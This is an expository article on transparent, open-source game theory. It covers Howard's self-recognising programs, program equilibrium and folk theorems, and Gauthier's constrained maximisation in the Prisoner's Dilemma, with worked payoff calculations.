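# Transparent artificial worlds: testing cooperative strategies among agents that can read each other's dispositions

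## What it means for agents to read each other's dispositions

A transparent artificial world is a game, run on a computer or worked out on paper, in which each agent can inspect the others' decision procedures before it acts. Philosophers, game theorists and AI researchers build such worlds to find out whether a cooperative principle benefits the agents who follow it when none of them can hide their dispositions. In 1971 the game theorist Nigel Howard analysed players who condition their choices on each other's policies. In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a visible disposition to keep agreements benefits even someone who cares only about their own ends. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (J. V. Howard, 1988) describes an imaginary tournament of computer programs that receive each other's code. Computer scientists have since taken over this work, and language models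 now write some of the programs.

A transparent artificial world has four parts: a game, usually the Prisoner's Dilemma; a set of entrants, called the pool; a rule for what each entrant can see of the others; and a scoring method. The pool matters as much as the game, because a strategy that wins in one pool can lose in another.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a homely case: two programmers share a computer, and each decides whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it. Each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other opens up, and worst by opening up alone. J. V. Howard's payoffs, with Row's listed first, are these:

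| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The worked examples from here on use these numbers unless a study uses its own. For example, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses 5, 3, 1 and 0.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection earns Row one unit more in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

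With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row's expected payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*q*. Row controls only *p*, so Row does best by never cooperating, provided *q* stays fixed when *p* changes. It does between opaque players, because Column learns nothing about Row's choice before choosing. That is why Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, specifies opaque players in a one-shot game when calling defection dominant. Suppose instead that Column can read Row's rule and cooperates with the same probability as Row. Then *q* equals *p*, Row's expected payoff becomes 1 + *p*, and Row does best by always cooperating.

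J. V. Howard avoids questions of free will and backwards causation and replaces the people with programs that read each other. Whoever submits a program therefore affects what the opposing program does. This causal link is missing from the older argument that similar players should cooperate because they will end up choosing alike. The usual reply to that argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), is that neither player's choice causes the other's, however alike they are.

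### Acts, dispositions and how much of them shows

An act is a single choice to cooperate or defect. A disposition is the rule that determines what an agent does against each possible opponent. Two agents that both defect against a defector perform the same act, but their dispositions differ if only one of them would cooperate with a cooperator.

Gauthier's philosophy relies heavily on this distinction. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people similarly disposed, because having it brings the greatest benefit. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Sobel also highlights Gauthier's idea of choosing a disposition to choose actions. A sceptic can accept the first step but question the second. Once my visible good character has secured your cooperation,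 I still gain 1 by defecting just this once, so the sceptic can ask why you would expect me not to.

How much the question matters depends on how well players can read each other. Others learn nothing about an opaque player's intentions before they choose, while a fully transparent player's intentions are completely visible. Gauthier calls players in between translucent, meaning that others can read them better than chance but not with certainty. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries could come closer, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines this scale mathematically. Each player's program receives a belief about the opponent, which assigns a probability to each program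 the opponent might have submitted. Under full transparency the belief identifies the right program with certainty, and under full opacity it is the same whatever the opponent submitted, so the players face the ordinary dilemma.

The upper end of that scale is still a weaker thing than many arguments need. Call transparency strong when it meets all of these conditions:

- Each agent can read the others' whole decision procedure. J. V. Howard counts any data that a program has stored, such as a record of earlier games, as part of the program. Without that rule two agents could look identical and act differently because they remember different things.
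- The procedure on display is the one that acts. A person's declared intention can fail here, since the person may drop it when the moment comes. A program passes easily. Tennenholtz traces this to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, so the text the opponent inspects is the text the machine runs.
- The reader can work out what the procedure will do. Possession of the text does not guarantee this. An obvious way to use it is to simulate the opponent, feeding it one's own code, and then pick the best reply. If the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever moves. J. V. Howard's tournament therefore has a time limit, and the paper is explicit that players who know each other's algorithms may still be unable to forecast each other's moves.

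Ordinary game theory assumes that each player knows the others are rational, knows that they know it, and so on. J. V. Howard objects that this assumption is unclear until someone defines "rational", and instead assumes that players know each other's programs. K. G. Binmore suggested the idea, imagining players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.

In Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s, each pair of programs played about 200 rounds, and a program saw only its opponent's past moves. Tit for Tat used this history to reward and punish its opponent, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. In a transparent world, two agents can respond to each other's rules even if they meet only once and have no history.

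### Rules that give no answer

Once agents can condition on each other, their rules can easily fail to determine what happens. If Row's rule is "do the same as Column" and Column's is "do the opposite of Row", no pair of moves satisfies both, because Row's rule requires the moves to match and Column's requires them to differ. If both players imitate each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which occurs. If each player does the opposite of the other, one must cooperate and the other defect, but either could be the defector.

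When two agents each either imitate or oppose the other, their dispositions never determine exactly one outcome. In a computer, this failure appears as an endless loop. Making either agent unconditional solves the problem because the other then has a fixed move to respond to. If two people both hold the rule "I'll cooperate if you will," the rule doesn't yet settle what either of them will do.

Nigel Howard's repair, in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), was to sort rules into levels and let a rule depend only on rules from the level below. Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, a book on collective action without a state, lays out the construction. At the bottom is the ordinary dilemma. One level up, Row still picks a plain act, but Column picks a policy that responds to it, and there are four of those:

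| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Same as Row | Opposite of Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Seeing the other player's *act* before choosing does not help cooperation here. The only equilibrium is for Row to defect and for Column to defect whatever Row does. Mutual cooperation with Column playing "same as Row" is not an equilibrium, because Column can get 3 by switching to "always defect". This is the same game as one in which Column moves second, and David Hume described it in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens later won't help today because he knows the other will have no reason to help tomorrow.

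Seeing the other player's *policy* does. At the next level, Row picks a rule that assigns an act to each of Column's four policies. Of the sixteen possible rules, three matter, and the table gives Row's payoff from each of those three.

| Row's rule | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column imitates | Column does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect against everyone | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
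| Cooperate with the imitator and the unconditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperate with the imitator only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No loop can arise. Row's rule is to cooperate with imitators, so Row cooperates, and Column imitates Row by cooperating too. Column also has no reason to switch policies, because Row cooperates only with an imitator and any other policy would give Column 1 or 0 instead of 2.

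The bottom row also illustrates weak dominance, in which one rule does at least as well as another against every opponent and better against at least one. The bottom rule, cooperating only with the imitator, weakly dominates cooperating with both the imitator and the unconditional cooperator, because it earns 3 rather than 2 in one column and the same in the other three. It also weakly dominates defecting against everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the bottom rule with the reciprocal cooperator that the philosopher Peter Danielson later built as a program.

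This level has three equilibria, one for each rule in the table. In one, Column always defects and so does Row. In the other two, Row uses a cooperative rule, Column imitates Row, and each player gets 2. As Taylor reconstructs the argument, neither player would expect the equilibrium that both like least, and Row then chooses between the cooperative rules by weak dominance. Higher levels add no new outcomes.

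The game theorist Anatol Rapoport declared the paradox resolved, but Taylor disagrees. Players in a true one-shot dilemma choose without knowing each other's strategy, so however much they reason about policies, each must simply cooperate or defect. For their rules to be truly conditional, they would need a referee to collect both rules and work out the moves, which is equivalent to letting one player move after the other. Even a referee can't work out the moves unless the rules are on different levels, with one player as the imitator and the other as the one who reads the imitator, and nothing in the dilemma determines who takes which role. Nigel Howard's *Prisoner's dilemma* (1976) offered a later version of the solution as descriptive rather than normative, but that doesn't help much, because Taylor rejects the solution as a description of people choosing separately.

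The theory of levels does seem to fail, for Taylor's reason, as an account of prisoners in separate cells. In a designed world, though, a computer can be the referee, which leaves only the awkward question of which agent goes on which level.

### Programs in place of levels

A program game removes the levels. Each player submits a program, which receives the other players' code as input and chooses a move. "Cooperate if the opponent's code contains the word *cooperate*, otherwise defect" is a legal but foolish entry. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with the idea and Tennenholtz with formalizing it. Others call program games open-source games.

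Without levels, imitators can again end up waiting for each other, so each designer needs some way to prevent this. J. V. Howard sets a time limit, and Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops. Duclaux and colleagues require the admissible programs to be mutually halting, meaning that each one stops and outputs a move when given any other as input. All of these rules restrict which conditional strategies can enter, so they are among the assumptions behind each designer's results.

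A set of submitted programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. For example, two copies of a self-recogniser, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, form a program equilibrium. Each player earns 2, and a player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1. Tennenholtz remarks that this gives a working meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", the phrase that caused the problem with two imitators.

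Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, and there are many others. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that some mix of moves would yield, provided each player gets at least what they could secure against opponents trying to minimize their payoff. In this dilemma that minimum is 1. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time. By the formula above, Row expects 1 and Column 2.5. Both players can sustain this by submitting the same program, which prescribes these moves and defects against any program whose text differs. Row does much worse than Column but can't gain by submitting a different program. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is therefore rather weak evidence that agents would reach it.

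One way to find out where they would arrive is to let strategies compete over many generations. In the usual form of replicator dynamics, a strategy's share *x* of the population changes at the rate *x* times the difference between its payoff and the population's average payoff, so strategies that earn more than the average grow. Suppose a share *x* of the population are self-recognisers and the rest always defect. A self-recogniser earns 2 against its own kind and 1 against a defector, so 1 + *x* on average, while a defector earns 1 from everybody. The self-recognisers grow from any starting share, but very slowly when they are one per cent of the population, because they then earn only 0.01 more than defectors on average.

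If unconditional cooperators replace them, the result reverses. The cooperators now earn 2*x* and the defectors 1 + 2*x*, so the cooperators' share falls from any starting level until they are gone. While any of them remain, an agent that defects against them earns more than one that cooperates with them but behaves the same in every other match. Once they are gone, the two agents earn the same, so the dynamics no longer favour either.

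## Howard's tournament of programs that recognise their copies

In 1966, before the idea of programs that read each other, Anatol Rapoport put forward an argument for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Douglas Hofstadter restated it in *Scientific American* in 1983. Suppose both players are completely rational and fully understand their situation. Row can then reason that Column, who is very like Row and faces the same problem, will reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. If their choices are bound to match, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so should cooperate.

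J. V. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and tried to make sense of it with the tournament in the 1988 *Theory and Decision* paper.

### Two ways to read the argument

Whether the argument works depends on which probabilities Row uses. An evidential reasoner treats their own choice as evidence about Column's. Suppose Column matches Row's choice with probability *r*, whichever choice Row makes. Row then expects 2*r* from cooperating and 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*, from defecting. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when *r* is above three quarters, so Column needn't be an exact replica.

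A causal reasoner counts only what Row's choice brings about. Column chooses separately, so defection still wins by 1, however alike the players are.

Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential reasoners take only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million, while causal reasoners take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

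The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a payoff table to show the connection between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Each player who cooperates puts an amount *m* in the other's opaque box, and each player who defects takes a smaller amount *t* from their own transparent box, in addition to whatever is in their opaque box. Setting *m* = 2 and *t* = 1 gives Howard's table. Hurley and Bermúdez argue that the two puzzles differ in important ways, and philosophers still disagree after decades of increasingly technical work.

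Howard lists other cases with the same odd structure, such as A. J. Ayer's Calvinist, who abstains from sin in order to have been saved, but doesn't try to settle them. The paper replaces the players with programs, so that a player can check whether the other is "very like me".

### Masked players

In Howard's imaginary tournament, unlike Axelrod's, players can't recognise individual opponents. They can recognise an opponent's type by reading the text of its program, and two players are of the same type if they have the same program. Several copies of each program enter, and each player meets every other player once.

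Howard uses a self-recogniser, which the paper calls MIRROR and later authors call CliqueBot, to answer the objection that Row has no reason to read Column's text. According to the objection, defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whatever Row learns about Column's move, so Row may as well defect without reading.

Take a tournament with five self-recognisers and five programs that always defect. Each player has nine games.

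| | Games against copies of itself | Games against the other type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recogniser | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 13 |
| Defector | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 9 |

The self-recognisers' advantage comes entirely from playing against their copies. A single self-recogniser among nine defectors would score 9, the same as everyone else, and each further copy adds 1 to the score of the self-recognisers already there. Adding one unconditional cooperator to Howard's ten players would give each of them 3 more points, while the cooperator would score 0.

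J. Graaskamp's program in Axelrod's tournament had tried something similar without access to any code, using the first 56 moves to work out whether it was playing a copy of itself.

Howard regards a population of self-recognisers as a solution to the one-shot dilemma, just as a population of Tit for Tat programs is a solution to the repeated one. Everyone cooperates, and a small group of invaders would do badly and die out. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, checks this against the biologists' definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. Such a strategy must be a best reply to itself, and if a rival does equally well against it, it must do better against the rival than the rival does against its own kind. A population of defectors fails the second condition, because self-recognisers do as well against defectors as defectors do,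 and better against each other. A population of self-recognisers meets the definition, because they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. Nakayama compares cooperating, defecting and self-recognising, and finds that only self-recognising is stable.

Howard's tournament supports less of Rapoport's argument than it may seem to. A causal reasoner would also submit a program that recognises its copies if the tournament contained other copies of it. But two people in separate cells have no program text to show each other, so the disagreement over Rapoport's argument remains in their case.

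### How a program checks for its own text

A program that recognises its copies seems to need a complete copy of itself to compare with the opponent. But that copy would be part of the program, so it would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

Howard avoids the regress by writing the program in two parts. The first part is a set of instructions, and the second is the same words in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's first part matches the quoted words, and that the rest of the opponent's program is those words in quotation marks. The program uses the quoted words for both checks, so it never needs a complete copy of itself.

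The paper's appendix gives this as a 37-line program in BASIC, a simple programming language. The first eighteen lines carry out the comparison, and the next eighteen repeat them as stored data. The program goes through the stored data twice. On the first pass, it compares the stored lines one by one with the opponent's first eighteen lines. On the second, it puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and compares the result with the opponent's next eighteen. If everything matches and the opponent's last line is END, it prints "Same Program". It stops at the first mismatch.

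Tennenholtz doesn't need the trick, because the programming language in that paper has a built-in name for a program's own text. Nakayama shows that the trick is also far more general than Howard's use of it, which covers only the simplest relation between two programs, being identical. For any relation between two programs that an algorithm can always decide, the second recursion theorem implies that there is a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that stand in this relation to it.

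### One extra space

Howard saw straight away that the program's main weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If someone copies the program from the appendix, adds spaces to one line and changes the matching line of stored data, the new program recognises its own copies just as well as the original does, but the new program and the original defect against each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) calls this kind of cooperation "brittle", and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of someone from a different community who writes the same program slightly differently.

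Differences in spacing would lower the self-recognisers' scores in the tournament above. If three of the five have one spacing and two have another, the three score 11 each and the two score 10. If all five differ, they each score 9, no more than the defectors. Howard remarks that people who cooperate within their own group but not with groups that differ only minutely are "scarcely unknown in the real world".

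In a looser variant of Howard's test, the program looks for the subroutine, or self-contained part, that its opponent uses to play the dilemma, and cooperates if this matches its own. The rest of the two programs can differ completely. They can even keep records of earlier games, provided they don't consult them when playing the dilemma. Howard introduces this variant to answer a different objection, that two players with the same program are one player and so aren't playing a game. Two programs that share only a subroutine are clearly separate individuals, like twins.

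It would be better still for a program to cooperate with every program that behaves as it does, however the other is written. Nakayama explains that no program can do this because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs would always give the same output. A program can instead recognise a family, which consists of an ancestor and the programs made from it by a fixed procedure that adds redundant instructions without changing what the program does. An algorithm can check whether two programs share an ancestor, because no ancestor has a larger code number than its descendants, so there are only finitely many candidates to try. Each member of the family can then cooperate with all the others, of which there may be infinitely many.

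Separate families still defect against each other, and Rice's theorem also rules out a program that recognises the members of all of them. Nakayama proves that for every such family there is an outsider that behaves exactly as the members do. It cooperates with them, but they don't recognise it and defect, so it gets 0 from each of them. It also defects against its own copies, and it can't survive for long in a population that contains the family. Howard's strict test loses a lot of possible cooperation, but it makes a self-recogniser unexploitable, because the program cooperates only with an identical text, which cooperates back.

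Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) drop the comparison of texts altogether and build programs that cooperate on finding a proof about the opponent's behaviour.

### Why a label can be faked and the code cannot

The cooperation between copies looks rather like kindness between relatives, but Howard separates the two. When relatives share genes, the genes gain from both players' payoffs, so the right figures are the sums:

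| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does, so the dilemma has disappeared. Self-recognisers have no such common interest. Each plays for its own score and would raise it by defecting if the other's move stayed the same.

To show that cooperation doesn't depend on relatedness, Howard describes a symbiotic pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. In a tournament with five of each, every player would score 14, with 2 points from each of five games and 1 point from each of the other four.

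Biologists had already thought of a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them behave altruistically towards anyone with that label. But a mutant may have the beard without the altruism. Once everyone has a beard, genuine carriers cooperate with everyone while mimics defect, so the genuine carriers die out.

In Howard's tournament, a program's text is both the label that the self-recogniser checks and the gene that determines behaviour. A mimic would have to match the self-recogniser's text character for character, and would then behave exactly as the self-recogniser does. Changing one instruction to make it defect would break the match. A comment promising cooperation would be a green beard, since anyone could paste it into a program that defects. If an entrant could show one program and run another, the displayed program would also be only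 a label.

In 1988, Howard doubted that green beards occurred in nature and thought it even less likely that any organism directly reads another's genetic code. Nakayama mentions a case in between, the economist A. J. Robson's "secret handshake" mutants, which recognise each other by a signal. Robson also considered cheats, but Nakayama's model excludes them by assuming that every program displays its true code number.

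### Fast programs and slow ones

So far every program has had the same power to read the others. Howard then imagines that some run on fast computers and others on slow ones, and that a fast program always has time to calculate what a slow one will do against it. The fast program could then play the same move it predicts the slow one will make, instead of copying the opponent's last move as Tit for Tat does. Howard calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT.

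A slow program that meets the fast program faces Newcomb's problem. The fast program forecasts the slow program's move and plays the same one. Whichever move it has forecast, the slow program would earn 1 more by defecting. But the forecast is never wrong, so a slow program gets 1 if it defects and 2 if it cooperates. Howard concludes that it should cooperate, despite the dominance argument. The programmer can agree without choosing between causal and evidential reasoning, because the forecast is based on the program's text, which the programmer is still writing. The original puzzle would return if the player could change their decision after the forecast, but a submitted program can't do that.

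Suppose several people with slow computers know the fast program's text. Each stores a copy of it and writes a program that cooperates only with the fast program and with copies of itself. The tournament has two copies of the fast program, which recognise each other, and two copies of each of four slow programs. A fast program cooperates with all nine opponents and scores 18. A slow program scores 12, with 4 points from the two fast programs, 2 from its own copy and 6 from the other six slow programs. The fast program never beats an opponent in a game, because it always makes the same move as its opponent. It comes first because everyone cooperates with it, while each slow program ends up in mutual defection in six of its nine games.

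No program can hold this position for good. Howard supposes that the rules require only that each program eventually stops. A program could then simulate the first *N* steps of its opponent, copy the predicted move if the opponent finishes within those steps, and defect if it doesn't. A larger *N* lets the program predict more opponents, and *N* can always be increased, so the series of better programs never ends. There is, in Howard's words, "no godlike program superior to all others".

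### Which payoffs can become equilibria

Just before the paper went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had already independently established the result about self-recognition and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004 found the same program again and used it to prove a much broader result. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after an older result about repeated games that many people knew before anyone published it.

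Tennenholtz's theorem covers any game with finitely many players and moves. For each player there is a threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player down when the player replies as well as possible. In symbols, player *i*'s threat point is

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s strategies of *i*'s payoff).

Now pick any plan, possibly with random moves, that gives every player at least their threat point. All the players submit the same text, which contains each player's part in the plan and, for each player who might deviate, the moves by which the others would punish that player. When it runs, the program takes these steps:

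- It looks up which player it is acting for.
- It compares every other player's text with its own.
- If some player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.
- If all the texts match, it plays its own part in the plan.

The program first checks which player it is acting for, so identical texts can make different moves if the plan calls for them. No player can gain by submitting a different text, because the other players' programs would then punish that player by holding their payoff to the threat point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the threat point is 1, the program becomes the self-recogniser if the plan is for everyone to cooperate.

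This leaves out some payoffs, because Tennenholtz's players randomise independently. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this with a contest in which two players each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both give way they get nothing. The threat point is 2. The best fair arrangement is to let chance decide who gives way, which is worth 5 to each on average, but players who randomise separately will sometimes both fight or both give way. If both fight with the same probability, the most each can expect is 3⅛, when that probability is five eighths. Kalai and colleagues give this figure for a slightly more complicated version of the contest.

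They close the gap with what they call commitment devices, which stand in for the programs. A player's device contains a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole unit, and use the remainder to pick an outcome from the plan. In the contest, a remainder below one half could mean that Row fights and Column gives way, and any other remainder the reverse. If Row picks 0.7 and Column picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the remainder is 0.3 and Row gets the 10. Neither player can rig this draw if the other picks a number at random, because the remainder is then random too. If the plans differ, both play their fallback moves, each chosen to hold the other player to the threat point. A player who proposes a different plan therefore expects at most 2 instead of 5.

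Every payoff that a joint plan can produce, and that gives both players at least their threat points, can then be reached in equilibrium. Each player can also still play the original game without committing. Kalai and colleagues avoid the loops that arise with conditional strategies by letting a device respond only to the opponent's device, never to the move it produces. In their example of a loop, two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy.

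They also give a more everyday version of the self-recogniser. In a divorce settlement with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so both spouses can hire one and settle amicably.

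### Too many equilibria

The theorems are powerful but of little help to someone who has to write a program. In Howard's game, if Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, both players get at least 1 whenever neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Every such pair of probabilities is an equilibrium for some program text. In one of them, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates nine times out of ten, which gives Row 1.8 and Column 2.1.

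Suppose Row's designer writes the program for full cooperation and Column's designer writes the one for the nine-tenths plan. Both programs belong to cooperative equilibria, and the two plans are nearly the same. But the texts differ, so each program punishes the other, and both players get 1. The theorems rely on the same comparison of texts, which can fail because of one extra space. The designers must therefore agree on both the spacing and the division of the gains.

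*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that in other games, full transparency can allow equilibria that are much worse for some or all players than those of the game without transparency. This can't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the harshest punishment is the defection that the players would have suffered anyway. The paper proposes showing agents only a measure of how similar they are, which under certain conditions leaves a single best equilibrium that treats both players equally.

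Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. Any contract that benefits both would do, but the sale goes through only if they both sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking first, but quite likely to if they can, even though nothing they say is binding. The players in Howard's ideal population don't talk first, but they all copy the same program from the appendix.

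## Gauthier's case for a visible disposition to cooperate

Unlike Howard's self-recogniser, which looks for a matching text, David Gauthier's cooperator looks for a matching disposition, so two such cooperators can cooperate even if they have nothing else in common. Gauthier set out the argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to give people who care only about their own ends a reason to keep moral rules.

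He hadn't always thought there was such a reason. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a Stanford lecture from the years he was finishing the book, Gauthier (1983) recalls reading out a paper on morality and self-interest, probably in November 1965. Afterwards the philosopher Howard Sobel took him aside, sketched a payoff table and said, "You're talking about the Prisoners' Dilemma." In 1967 Gauthier still wrote that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one, but in the lecture he says "I was wrong" about this.

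The dilemma suited Gauthier's purpose because each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by their own, as in Howard's table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he had games with such payoffs in mind.

### Why egoists get worse opportunities

Gauthier borrows an example from Russell Hardin to show that egoists do badly as a group. Ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and every unit is worth $1 to each of the ten. If they all pay, each gets $10 of benefit for $5. But anyone who refuses saves $5 and loses only $1 of benefit, so egoists all refuse and get nothing.

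An egoist can accept all this and remain unmoved, because refusing was the best choice given what the others did, and their choices caused the damage. Thomas Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who changes the payoffs by punishing people who break agreements. Gauthier instead wants people to adopt a constraint while the payoffs stay the same, so he has to show that each egoist is worse off for being an egoist.

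Gauthier answers that a person's way of choosing affects the situations they face. Egoists make the most of their opportunities, but other people offer them worse ones. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act with the highest expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects the others to cooperate, the arrangement is nearly optimal and fair, and it can expect to benefit. Otherwise it defects. The last two conditions would rule out some of the lopsided equilibria that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, such as the plan that gives Row 1 and Column 2.5.

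Gauthier imagines people who each know they will face such a choice exactly once in their lives, so reputation plays no part in the argument. If they can read each other's dispositions reliably, they still have reason to become constrained maximisers.

### When everyone is transparent

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier as weighing two competing arguments about transparent agents. Gauthier rejects the argument for straightforward maximisation, which is that a straightforward maximiser can match the constrained maximiser's payoff whatever the others do, and can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting when they cooperate. This argument mistakenly holds the others' behaviour fixed even though they can see the agent's disposition.

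In the argument that Gauthier endorses, other agents can respond to an agent's disposition. Constrained maximisers recognise a straightforward maximiser and defect against it, so it gets 1 from everybody. A constrained maximiser also gets 1 from straightforward maximisers, but it gets 2 from other constrained maximisers. It therefore never does worse than a straightforward maximiser, and it does better if it meets even one other constrained maximiser. The last column of this table adds an opponent that the argument leaves out.

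| Payoff to | Against a constrained maximiser | Against a straightforward maximiser | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With enough unconditional cooperators in the pool, the straightforward maximiser comes out ahead, and Danielson later changed which opponents the constrained agent cooperates with.

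As with two imitators, the rules of two constrained maximisers also don't settle on their own whether they cooperate. Gauthier assumes that each reads the other's willingness and forms the right expectation. That assumption may be good enough for people, but a programmer would have to specify how the agent does both.

### When reading is imperfect

People are at best translucent, and they make mistakes in both directions. They miss fellow cooperators, and they trust people who then defect. The book works out how good their judgement has to be. Set the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the victim's payoff at 0. Mutual defection pays *n*, and mutual cooperation pays a larger amount, *c*. Three further quantities describe the population:

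- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward maximiser for one of its own kind and cooperates with it.

Everyone starts from *n*, the payoff when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they cooperate and it gains *c* − *n*. It meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* it trusts the wrong person and loses the whole of *n*. Its expected payoff is therefore

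*n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*.

A straightforward maximiser does better than *n* only when it meets a constrained maximiser and fools it, so it expects

*n* + *rq*(1 − *n*).

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Removing *n* from both and dividing by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives the condition

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/(*r*(*c* − *n*)).

The first fraction on the right compares the gain from fooling a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second represents the loss from misplaced trust, and it rises as constrained maximisers become scarce.

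Dividing Howard's payoffs by three puts them on this scale, with *n* at one third and *c* at two thirds. The right-hand side then simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Smallest ratio of *p* to *q* at which they break even |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 2 |
| One half | 3 |
| One quarter | 5 |
| One tenth | 11 |
| One hundredth | 101 |

If constrained maximisers in an evenly divided population recognise each other two times in three and trust a straightforward maximiser one time in five, the ratio of these rates is 3⅓, just above the threshold of 3. In Howard's units, constrained maximisers then average 1.23 and straightforward maximisers 1.20. If misplaced trust rises to one time in four, the ratio falls to 2⅔, and straightforward maximisers average 1.25 while constrained maximisers average 1.21.

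The share of constrained maximisers matters just as much. With chances of two thirds and one fifth, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when they make up more than three sevenths of the population (about 43 per cent). Under replicator dynamics they would spread from any share above that and die out from any share below it, so a small group can't spread through a population of straightforward maximisers if people meet at random. Howard's self-recognisers can grow from any starting share because a program that compares texts exactly never mistakes a defector for its copy. When *q* is zero, constrained maximisers do better however rare they are and however often they fail to recognise each other, but when *q* is positive they do worse if they are rare enough.

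Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds a kind of error that Gauthier's calculation leaves out. When two constrained maximisers meet, one may trust the other without being trusted in return, and so be exploited by accident. With Howard's payoffs, such accidents help constrained maximisers on average, because one gets 3 and the other 0, an average of 1½ each, while mutual defection would have given them 1 each.

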